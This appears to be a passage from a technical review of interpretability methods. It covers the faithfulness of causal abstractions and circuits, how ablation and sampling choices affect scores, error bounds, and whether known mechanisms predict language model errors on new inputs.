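In layer 7 of the addition network, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the required faithfulness was 0.9 or higher, and did equally well at 0.8. The second task was to evaluate formulas such as "not (X and not Y)". Each formula combines two truth values with an "and" or an "or" and has three places for an optional "not", which makes 64 possible inputs. At full faithfulness in layer 10, single models covered at most 50% of the inputs in one comparison, and the combined model covered 75%. In another comparison, single models covered under 50% and the combined model covered 88%.

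The first of these increases is less impressive than it looks, because exchanges that did nothing could also produce it. On the 32 inputs where the variable X is true, every exchange replaces "true" with "true", so the high-level model predicts no change. A patch with no effect on the network therefore passes every test on these inputs, which gives 50% coverage. A second model, whose variable is X after its optional "not", can cover 16 of the remaining 32 inputs in the same way, because its variable has the same value on all 16. This brings the coverage to 48 out of 64, or 75%.

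The real exchanges probably had some effect. At a required faithfulness of 0.8, every single model covered all 64 inputs, whereas a patch with no effect would have an IIA of about 75% for variables like these. The 88% is also higher than two such models could reach if the patches had no effect. This problem affects the addition results much less, since only 100 of the 1,000 inputs share any one value of X.

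### When a combination becomes a bag of heuristics

Strength does not penalize the use of many models. At the extreme, a researcher could assign each input to its own model, leaving no pairs within any group to test. The result would be a lookup table with perfect faithfulness. Even with only two groups of 500 inputs, about half of all pairs contain one input from each group, and the greedy method ignores the results of exchanges between them.

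The method also produces a list of tested inputs instead of a rule, so it doesn't tell a researcher which procedure the network will use on an untested input. The invented example does have a rule, based on whether X is at most 3. Three procedures with a short rule for choosing among them are a reasonable algorithm, but fifty procedures with no such rule would effectively be a bag of heuristics.

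However, a combined model activates only one procedure per input, so it would poorly describe Llama3-8B's arithmetic, in which many heuristics contribute to each answer.

For three-number addition, the combination might be a single algorithm, because holding X and Y separately and holding X + Y are successive stages of one procedure. If the inputs at the earlier stage in layer 7 reached the later stage by layer 9, the network would be running one algorithm at different speeds for different inputs. If some inputs always went through X + Y and others through Y + Z, the network would have at least two ways to compute the total. Following the same inputs through several layers could help settle this, but Pîslar and colleagues combined models in only one layer.

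### Two earlier partial matches

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) had already looked for inputs on which an algorithm fits. It studied a version of the language model BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A procedure called natural logic solves this task by comparing matching phrases and combining the results. The paper tested the procedure's variables one at a time on 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly. For each variable, it looked for the largest group of examples in which every exchange succeeded in both directions.

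The best-fitting variable, the relation between the two sentences' object phrases, fitted a group of 383 examples. The other variables fitted between 55 and 214, and no variable fitted more than 25 in a less accurate recurrent network. Geiger and colleagues counted a group only if at least one exchange changed the answer. The evidence for the object-phrase relation specifically is weaker than the 383 suggests, because a rival that also included the first sentence's subject noun fitted 372.

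Two years later, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied distributed alignment search to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights. They asked it to say "yes" only if a price was between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Four proposed algorithms all solve the task perfectly, but their best scores differed:

| Proposed algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
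|---|---|---|
| Check the price against the lower limit, then the upper | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate variable for each check | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Find the middle of the range and measure the distance to it | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Store the whole range as one variable | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues reject the last two algorithms, so they treated an IIA of about 0.70 as failure. That score was only 0.10 to 0.12 above the score for a random rotation. The same search on an untrained network of the same design reached up to 0.69, about what a program would get by always giving the most common answer.

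When the researchers changed the prompts, the scores of Alpaca's alignments mostly stayed high, while those of the untrained network's alignments dropped to zero. An alignment fitted with the limits $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.95 when tested with the limits $2.51 and $5.51. Others scored 0.83 after the researchers added irrelevant text or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

A score near 0.70 can also be a good sign. The algorithm with two separate checks scored 0.71 on 1,000 prompts chosen because Alpaca answered them all wrongly. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca was using the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly missing the right answer.

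### How the ablation helps define the task

Circuit scores also depend on the ablation method, so they need the same caution. Miller and colleagues compared seven published circuit studies and found that no two ablated in the same way. The studies differed in whether they ablated components or connections, which token positions they ablated, and what they replaced the original activations with.

For the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, replacing activations with those from another sentence gave lower faithfulness than replacing them with an average. Ablating at every token position also lowered faithfulness. Faithfulness rose when the average covered more sentences, and it was higher for sentences that repeat the first name than for those that repeat the second.

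The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the network's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Dividing by small logit differences can produce extreme percentages, and Miller and colleagues found a few sentences with scores of tens of thousands of percent.

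Some of these choices have a right answer. If a researcher describes a circuit as a set of connections, the test should ablate connections. Other choices depend on what the researcher wants to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a compiler built it from a program. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are the letter x.

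The network uses one of its connections only to track each character's position. Positions are the same in every input, so substituting activations from another input preserves this information, and the circuit works without the connection. The circuit needs the connection if the activations are instead set to zero (zero ablation), because that destroys the information. Three automatic search methods seemed to make mistakes on this network because researchers compared their results with the circuit for zero ablation. All three were perfect when compared with the circuit for the kind of ablation actually used.

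The same applies to the sentence about Mary and John. Zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes whatever makes the network predict a name next. Mean ablation leaves that part intact and tests only for what determines which name the network predicts.

### One circuit can contain two mechanisms

Even with a suitable ablation, high faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two unrelated tasks: half the prompts were additions, and half asked which object was in a certain box. They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a single circuit containing 5% of the model's connections.

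| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task alone. Of its connections, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit and 28% from both. A researcher who treated the prompts as one task would have had no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

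Rai and colleagues then looked for similar mixtures within ordinary tasks. They made variants of four tasks, such as one with three people instead of two, and tested whether a circuit from one variant worked on another. Circuits worked in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for finding the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant, but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

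They propose sorting the prompts before searching for circuits. Their method estimates how much each connection matters for each prompt, groups prompts with similar estimates, and finds a circuit for each group. It separated unrelated tasks cleanly. Within tasks, it worked best for the seven pairs that had failed in both directions. Four of these divided clearly, with different circuits covering different variants. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. Like the combined models, this method produces groups that still need an explanation.

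### Many circuits can contain the same mechanism

The opposite mistake is to treat different circuits as different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five Pythia models on a simple copying task. Each prompt was a string of random words that repeated its first five words near the end, and the model had to continue with the sixth. The study varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a natural mixture. With three sets of prompts for each, this gave 75 circuits across the five models.

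Two interventions gave results that are consistent with the bands sharing a mechanism, although their circuits looked specialised. Circuits for rare words were larger in most of the models, and circuits for the same band shared more connections than circuits for different bands. But adding the connections found for only one band to a core that all the bands shared improved performance almost equally on every band. In the largest model, the gain was 0.756 on the band where the connections were found and 0.733 on the others. Exchanging activations between prompts from different bands gave an IIA of at least 0.94 in all but the smallest model.

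Much of the variation came from the search itself. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits for the same band, yet the three circuits performed almost identically on each other's prompts. If two paths can serve the same function, a search that removes connections one by one has to keep one of them, and small differences between prompts can determine which one it keeps.

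These results make the 86 one-way transfers harder to interpret. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits for common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. A transfer can therefore fail in one direction just because one circuit is bigger. The seven failures in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms. An important difference between the two studies, however, is that Rai and colleagues changed the structure of the prompts, which might well require a different computation, while Bayat Makou and colleagues held the computation fixed.

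To check that their test could detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the network had to copy a word from the prompt or look up an answer it had memorised. Separate ablations confirmed that six networks used different components for the two rules. In those networks, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the test did detect the difference. It would still miss very small differences, or differences in what a shared component does at particular positions.

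Accuracy also depended heavily on whether the test kept individual connections or whole components. When the researchers kept only the connections in the shared core of the largest model and ablated the rest, the model was 12% accurate. When they kept all the outgoing connections of the components in that core, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher. The second test is common, but its result includes the effect of connections that the search had rejected.

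### Error bounds on intervention scores

Researchers usually test only a sample of the possible interventions, and often report the result as a single number. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to attach an error bound. The first step is to state which inputs and which interventions the score is supposed to cover. The true score is then an average over that whole population, and the experiment estimates it. If the researcher fixes the number of interventions n in advance and each result lies between 0 and 1, a standard formula gives the margin of error:

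√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Here δ is the accepted risk that the true score lies outside the margin. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 interventions, the margin is 0.043, so an observed IIA of 70% means a true value between about 66% and 74%.

The formula fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good, because each check is another chance to be misled. One remedy is to divide the 5% risk, δ, among all possible stopping points by using 6δ/(π²n²) in place of δ after n interventions. These amounts never add up to more than δ, so the bound holds whenever the researcher stops. The margin is wider as a result. After 1,000 interventions it is 0.095, which gives a range of roughly 61% to 79%.

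Asiaee gets narrower margins from a method based on betting. A hypothetical gambler bets against a particular value for the true score, such as 0.90, before each new result. If 0.90 is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. If it does, the researcher can rule out 0.90. Testing every possible value this way leaves a range that shrinks quickly when the results vary little.

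For circuits in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, 2,000 interventions gave a margin of about 0.070 with the simpler method and 0.005 with betting. Confirming that a 13-head circuit scored at least 0.90 took 1,875 interventions with the simpler method and 102 with betting.

Researchers may also want to oversample interventions that are likely to fail, which they can do if they weight the results to correct for it. Suppose these difficult cases make up 10% of the population, and a researcher draws 70% of the sample normally and 30% only from difficult cases. Difficult cases are then 37% of the sample, so each counts as 0.10 / 0.37 = 0.27 of a result, while every other case counts as 1.43. The weighted average still estimates the original score. This method helps to find failures, but it can make confirming a high score slower. In one experiment, it raised the number of interventions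 needed from 64 to 131.

A narrow margin does not show that the score measures the right thing. In the GPT-2 experiment, a circuit of three name mover heads scored 0.964. These heads act near the end of the computation, so patching their activations into a corrupted run also brings in the results of earlier steps. Asiaee also limits each result to between 0 and 1, so a patch that restores 160% of the normal logit difference counts as a perfect match.

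The choice of interventions can matter far more than the margin. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. The simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each of those neurons had a 10% chance of being part of an exchange, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are valid for the interventions they cover, but reporting only the first would make the simplified network seem much closer to the original.

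Searching through many candidates also weakens the guarantee. A researcher who tests 20 circuits and reports the best one can correct for this by allowing each a 0.25% risk instead of 5%. But some problems remain even without sampling error. The Boolean task has only 4,032 ordered pairs of different inputs, so Pîslar and colleagues could test every one. Their 75% coverage is exact for that network and those alignments, but a patch that does nothing could still have produced it.

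## Prediction tests: what a known mechanism says about new inputs

Researchers usually test a proposed mechanism by changing something inside the network. Most people who use a network can only change the input, so for them an explanation is useful if it predicts what the network does on inputs nobody has studied. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about mechanisms should be predictive in this sense, as well as falsifiable and reproducible.

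An explanation might help to forecast:

- whether the network will answer correctly,
- which mistake it will make,
- where the explanation itself will stop holding.

The evidence is strongest for forecasts of whether a model will answer correctly, which researchers have tested on several tasks and more than a dozen language models. A few narrower studies have forecast particular mistakes. Researchers have also found many inputs on which an explanation fails, but usually by trying inputs out, and the explanation seldom led to the right forecast.

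### Counterfactual simulation

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a mechanism found on ordinary prompts can help tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones on altered prompts. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks whose mechanisms earlier work had at least partly identified. They altered each task in two ways that left the correct procedure unchanged.

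| Task | First alteration | Second alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Give the name that occurs only once (the indirect object task) | Chinese names | Reworded question |
| Decide whether a price is between two limits (the task used with Alpaca) | Different currency symbol | Typing errors |
| Name the country a city is in | Japanese template | Worked examples all from one country |
| Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on | An extra option with a false hint |
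| Pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | Longer passages | Reworded question |

These changes lowered the model's accuracy by between 1 and 27 percentage points.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the variable behind an answer still works when it is moved into a familiar prompt:

1. On ordinary prompts that the model answered correctly, use distributed alignment search to find the activations that hold a variable of the high-level model.
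2. Run the model on the new prompt, and save those activations.
3. Copy them into a run on an ordinary prompt that the model answered correctly.
4. Make the same exchange in the high-level model, and check whether the network's output matches.
5. Repeat this with other ordinary prompts. The score is the share of matches.

In the indirect object task, the variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. Suppose the model answers a prompt about two Chinese poets with the first poet's name. The researcher copies the variable from this run into a run on "Then, Anna and Ben were working at the school. Anna decided to give a book to". The model normally answers "Ben", the second name, but should now answer "Anna". If the copied variable changes the answer this way in nearly every ordinary prompt, the answer about the poets probably came from the usual mechanism and is probably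 right. If it works only some of the time, the model may have computed the variable badly or reached its answer in another way.

The researcher can take the variable's expected value from the new prompt or from the model's own answer. For a task like this one, only the second is useful in practice, because anyone who can work out the correct name from the prompt can check the model's answer directly.

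Another method, value probing, takes less compute because it skips the repeated exchanges. It trains a linear classifier to predict the variable's value from the same activations and uses the classifier's confidence as the score. Confidence should be low when the activations fall between those for two values or don't resemble those for any value. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

### How well the scores separate right from wrong

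Huang and colleagues measured each method by its AUC-ROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

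Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The results for price comparison show how differently the methods coped with a new currency symbol:

| Method | Ordinary prompts | New currency |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its first tokens | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Classifier trained on right and wrong answers, reading the prompt's last token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
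| The same kind of classifier, reading the variable's location | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The trained classifiers scored highest on ordinary prompts, but their scores fell the most when the currency changed. Huang and colleagues conclude that activations with a causal role in the task are the most robust predictors, but in this setting, moving the classifier to those activations raised its score only from 0.627 to 0.693. Most of the advantage came from testing how the variable behaves instead of training a classifier on past mistakes.

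Counterfactual simulation also helped more as the prompts became harder. In one version of the city task, the prompt contained two example cities from the same country, followed by a question about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model was 72% accurate, and confidence scored only 0.739, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931.

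A method with a high AUC-ROC can still raise many false alarms when wrong answers are rare. Suppose a method flags 80% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones, which is roughly what an AUC-ROC of 0.856 allows. Huang and colleagues used test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so about three quarters of the flagged answers would be wrong. But the model was right on 91% of the prompts with the new currency. Out of 1,000 answers to those prompts, the method would flag 72 of the 90 wrong ones and about 228 of the 910 right ones, so only about a quarter of the flagged answers would be wrong.

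The method gains little when researchers know little about the mechanism. For the multiple-choice questions, they knew something about how the model selects an option, but nothing about how it answers questions on law or algebra. On ordinary questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, below the 0.810 for the model's confidence. With the false hint added, counterfactual simulation scored slightly higher than confidence, 0.810 to 0.770.

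Locations with a higher IIA gave better forecasts, but as IIA approached 1, further increases brought no improvement. Some early layers held a variable that controlled the output almost perfectly but was little help in predicting whether the answer was right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables correctly whether or not its final answer is right, and goes wrong later.

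Counterfactual simulation also requires running the model on the new prompt first. It can therefore flag a doubtful answer, but developers can't use it to predict which kinds of prompt will lead to doubtful answers.

### Circuit overlap across number formats

Correctness can sometimes be predicted from a circuit, without a high-level model, as in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 13 open language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in four formats: numerals, and words in English, Spanish and Italian. For example, "44 + 22 =" became "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" in English. The models saw one worked example and answered without written working. Median accuracy was 87.4% with numerals, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in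 Italian.

To find the circuit for each format, they compared every problem with a version in which the signs were reversed, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They recorded the model's own answers to both and asked which MLP units made it prefer one answer over the other. Patching every unit separately would take too long, so they used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once. The estimate for a unit is

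(a(x) − a(x′)) × slope

where a(x) and a(x′) are its activations on the two versions, and the slope is how fast the preference changes as the unit's activation changes. The circuit is the 1% of units with the highest average estimates. This procedure never uses the correct answer, so it works even when the model is usually wrong.

The overlap between two circuits is the number of units in both, divided by the number in either. The average overlap with the numeral circuit was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. The three languages rank in the same order by the models' accuracy. An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of each circuit's units are also in the other, compared with about 1% for two random selections of 1% of the units.

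Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.75 for English and 0.58 for Spanish, while the 0.47 for Italian was not statistically significant. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 13 models. For English, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.92. Some other factor might also increase both overlap and accuracy.

Predictions for individual problems within one model avoid that objection. For each problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the estimated effects of the units in the numeral circuit, a sum they call the problem's loading. Higher loading correlated with correct answers in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The correlations were modest, with medians of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. Patching the circuit's real activations instead of estimating the effects gave similar results, and randomly chosen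 units were much less predictive.

The forecast is much better at identifying failures than successes. When a problem hardly engaged the numeral circuit, the model almost always got it wrong. A correct answer was more likely when the circuit was engaged, but far from certain, because the model could still fail for other reasons. The models' low accuracy makes failure easier to predict, especially in Italian, where always forecasting a wrong answer would be right about 93% of the time for a typical model. The English result is more informative because the models answered many more problems correctly.

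A simpler signal often did as well or better. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so it is high when the model is uncertain. De Varda and colleagues measured it just before the answer in Llama-3.1-8B, and calculated how much of the variation in correctness each signal explained:

| Format | Circuit loading | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
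| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Entropy is easier to compute than circuit loading, and neither requires knowing the correct answers. But loading provided some information beyond entropy in every format, and it performed at least as well as two classifiers trained on about 2,000 numeral problems.

De Varda and colleagues showed that a model can reuse the same circuit for a new format, but they did not identify the algorithm that the circuit implements. Their forecasts would work equally well whether the shared units implemented a unified algorithm or a bag of heuristics.

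### Circuit stability

The connection scores that Sun used to compare 64 kinds of addition problem in Gemma-2-2b also give a general measure of this kind of reuse. Once a researcher has divided a task into subtasks, the circuit stability for that division is the average of

ρ(c_s, c_t)

over random pairs of subtasks s and t, where c_s lists the connections' scores for subtask s and ρ is the correlation between their rankings. If the task can be divided in several ways, the lowest average counts.

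Sun tested the idea on logical expressions with phi-1.5, a small language model from 2023. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value never changes the answer, so "not (not True)" means the same as "not not True". A model that had learned this should use much the same circuit with and without brackets. But phi-1.5 used measurably different circuits, and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added brackets.

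The circuits again differed in expressions that also contained "and", but accuracy was much steadier. Brackets in these expressions can change the order of evaluation and therefore the answer. For example, "not (False and False)" is true, but "not False and False" is false, because "not" then applies only to the first term. Different circuits therefore accompanied failure in one case and reasonable performance in the other. To predict performance from a difference in circuits, a researcher has to know whether the two subtasks call for the same procedure.

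Sun also found that when Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged statements about sports, letting them write out their reasoning made their circuits more stable. The subtasks were random parts of one dataset, so the result mostly concerns how much the circuit varies from sample to sample. Sun acknowledges this and notes that two different circuits can implement the same algorithm. A low stability score is therefore a reason to test the model further, but it doesn't prove that the model has learned several procedures.

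### Forecasting which mistake a network makes

To predict a particular mistake, a researcher needs a more detailed account of what the network does. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose such an account for two older language models, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, which write numbers one digit at a time from left to right. People who add on paper work from right to left, so they know every carry by the time they need it. These models have to write the first digit of a sum before they have written the digits that determine the carry.

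In the proposed heuristic, the model looks only one digit ahead. For 147 + 293, the middle digits add up to 13, so there is a carry whatever the last digits are, and the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9. Whether this produces a carry depends on the last digits, 7 and 5, which the heuristic ignores, so the model guesses between 3 and 4. If the model uses this heuristic, errors in the first digit should occur when the middle digits add up to 9, and the digit should be off by one.

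Baeumel and colleagues tested this with five sets of 100 sums, which covered the possible kinds of carry. The models did well on the first digit in the three sets where looking one digit ahead was enough. They struggled in the two sets where the middle digits added up to 9, with a carry (246 + 155) or without one (256 + 142). A probe also detected little information about the last digit in the models' activations when the models wrote the first digit.

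The overall numbers fit less well than the paper suggests. It calculates that the heuristic should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, because only one of the 19 possible sums of two digits is ambiguous and half the guesses are right:

(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 0.974

But the 19 sums are not equally likely. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, and only one pair adds up to 18. With random digits, the heuristic would give the right answer about 95% of the time. Gemma-7B reached 97.1% without a worked example and 98.0% with one, and Mistral-7B reached 94.6% and 97.5%. Three of these four results are higher than the heuristic's, so the models probably do somewhat better than guess on the ambiguous sums. The heuristic correctly predicts which sums are difficult, but it seems to predict too many errors on them.

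Knowledge of individual components can also help researchers construct inputs that cause mistakes. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes attention heads that count the characters in a line of text, and a language model uses this count to predict where the line will break. The researchers looked at what else these heads respond to in other kinds of text, then inserted characters chosen to draw the heads' attention. In the original example, the model had given a line break a probability of 0.79. The more an insertion drew the heads' attention, the more it tended to disrupt that prediction. The same method worked when the prompt explicitly asked the model to compare lengths. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but because the researchers were looking for a weakness, it does not show how many of the model's ordinary mistakes the mechanism could explain.

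### Predictive patterns that do not cause the behaviour

A network's internals can also reveal which of several rules it will follow. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly:

- Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
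- Under the nesting rule, every closing bracket must also have an earlier opening bracket to match.

The string `())(()` satisfies only the counting rule, since its third bracket closes nothing. The training data contained no such strings, so the researchers could use them to find out which rule each network had learned.

In some networks, the attention heads distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from other positions. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings, even though the researchers had identified the heads using only ordinary strings. A similar pattern predicted how 79 other small networks turned English statements into questions.

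Many of these heads worked against the nesting rule, although one would expect them to carry it out. Li and colleagues replaced the attention patterns with uniform attention, so that every head attended equally to all earlier positions. This made networks worse at following the rule if they had heads that always attended to the offending brackets, but better if they had heads that switched target depending on how the string ended. The switching heads were far more common. Their presence predicted that a network would follow the rule, even though they made it follow the rule less reliably.

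This need not conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that causal variables make the best predictors, because the two studies made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared many networks trained on the same task, where a harmless or even harmful by-product can indicate which rule a network has learned. Huang and colleagues mostly compared different answers from one model. Someone with a single deployed model has no set of similarly trained networks in which to check whether a pattern is a reliable sign of the learned rule.

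The bracket networks also show why ablation on familiar inputs can mislead. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had a large effect on the new ones. The correlation between the two effects across networks was 0.24. A component can seem unimportant on ordinary inputs, perhaps because others compensate for its loss, and still matter greatly on new ones.

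Some one-layer networks followed neither rule on the new strings and instead accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They couldn't have relied on this heuristic for ordinary strings, because they would have accepted half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the heuristic was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it on familiar data. An explanation that was perfectly accurate for ordinary strings could therefore have left out the rule that determined the answers to new ones.

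### Simplified models outside their original data

An explanation can fail on new inputs because a rival explanation fit the original data just as well. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary translation network trained on texts in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. One neuron makes the network choose the masculine form in Spanish. "This neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" both fit the training data, and interventions on those texts cannot show which is right. The two descriptions make different predictions for a text about a woman doctor, and only the first implies that the network is biased.

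A simplified description can leave out something that matters only on new inputs, even when it involves no verbal label. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They then used 1,000 training sequences to find the most important directions in the queries and keys of the second layer's attention, and simplified the attention by keeping only those directions. Researchers often use this method to make activations easier to interpret.

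The simplified network, with only four directions, made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The four directions captured coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even. The original network also used finer differences in depth, which rarely mattered for familiar arrangements.

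Another simplification led to the opposite error, an overestimate of the original network's accuracy on deeply nested brackets. The second layer usually gave nearly all its attention to a single bracket, so Friedman and colleagues replaced its attention with a version that attended only to that one. The simplified network matched the original on unfamiliar arrangements too. But on brackets nested more than ten deep, where the original was about 75% accurate, the simplified network did slightly better, because the original's attention spread to other brackets.

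With eight directions, the simplified network made the same kinds of attention error as the original at shallow depths, attending to a bracket two levels too high or too low. Beyond depth ten, the two networks' errors no longer matched. A good account of a network's mistakes on familiar data may therefore fail to explain its mistakes on new inputs.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in small networks that they trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. Agreement fell most for predictions that require copying an earlier word. In the most extreme case, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original network to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other languages. They found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because ordinary code contains other clues to the correct bracket. The size of the gap therefore depends on how the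 new data differ, so success on one kind of unfamiliar data doesn't guarantee success on another.

### The indirect object circuit with repeated names

The three-step procedure proposed for GPT-2 small fails in both of these ways. It gives no answer when both names occur twice, but the model usually prefers the right one. Nainani and colleagues also tested sentences that mention the correct name three times, by adding two short remarks about Mary between the trip to the store and John's gift. A version of the procedure that removed only the most repeated name would wrongly choose "John" in these sentences.

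| Sentence | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Correct name twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Correct name three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model still favours "Mary" in the last case, by about 77% to 23%, so the procedure underestimates the model's preference for "Mary". The published circuit overestimates it, because the ablation removes the signals that "Mary" is also repeated. In the whole model, one of the heads that control which name the name movers avoid attends about equally to the two repeated names, but in the circuit it attends mostly to "John".

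The list of components was more accurate than either forecast. A new search on the sentences with three Marys found the same 26 heads, with 20 more connections than the original circuit. The new circuit's logit difference was 0.97, much closer to the model's 1.23.

Nainani and colleagues also found an influence that the procedure doesn't include. When both names occur twice, the model does better if the correct name comes first. They traced this partly to a head in an early layer that attends mainly to whichever name appeared first. The procedure gave reason to test repeated names, and the model did get worse on them, but the procedure didn't predict how often the model would still be right or that the order of the names would matter.

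## When an approximate claim is a good explanation

The three-step procedure for GPT-2 small describes the model's behavior well on ordinary sentences but poorly on those that repeat both names. A researcher could add a step for repeated names, then another for the influence of the object, and keep adding steps until the description matched the model on every sentence tested. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask why anyone should stop before that point. If a slightly different algorithm fits a network exactly, we need a reason to cite a simpler one that fits only approximately.

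Their example is a network that nearly solves the two-pairs task, which is to say whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. To make it concrete, suppose the network has a single weakness. When the second pair is a star and a moon, the network goes into the state it normally has for a matching pair, and its answer comes out wrong. Two algorithms could describe it, and they differ only in Q, the variable that records whether the second pair matches:

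- In the simple algorithm, Q is 1 if the last two objects are the same.
- In the amended algorithm, Q is 1 if the last two objects are the same, or if they are a star and a moon.

The network implements the amended algorithm exactly and the simple one only approximately. Most people would still say that the network compares the two objects and gets one comparison wrong. Geiger and colleagues suggest several reasons why this description might be right.

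### Reasons for citing the simpler algorithm

Only the simple algorithm lets us say that something inside the network was mistaken. On many philosophical accounts, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information in the task, and the state can misrepresent the thing. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, apply these three criteria to language models and point out that an ordinary probe tests only whether the information is there. Under the simple algorithm, Q means "these two match", which is false of a star and a moon, and this explains the wrong answer. Under the amended algorithm, Q means "these two match, or they are a star and a moon", so it is never false.

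This is a benefit of choosing the simple algorithm, but it can't be the reason for the choice, because someone could pair any network with any algorithm and call every disagreement a misrepresentation. Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise that misrepresentation seems to depend on already giving one description priority over a more accurate one. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) mentions a harder case, in which two people agree exactly about what a machine will do but attribute different programs to it. They disagree about which of its outputs are errors, and Dennett thinks there is no answer to which program it is really running.

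An experiment can at least show where the fault occurs. A researcher could run the network on a star and a moon, but replace Q's state with the one from a run where the second pair doesn't match. If the answer becomes correct, the error arose in computing Q and not afterwards. But the amended algorithm predicts the same repair, so the experiment doesn't favour either description.

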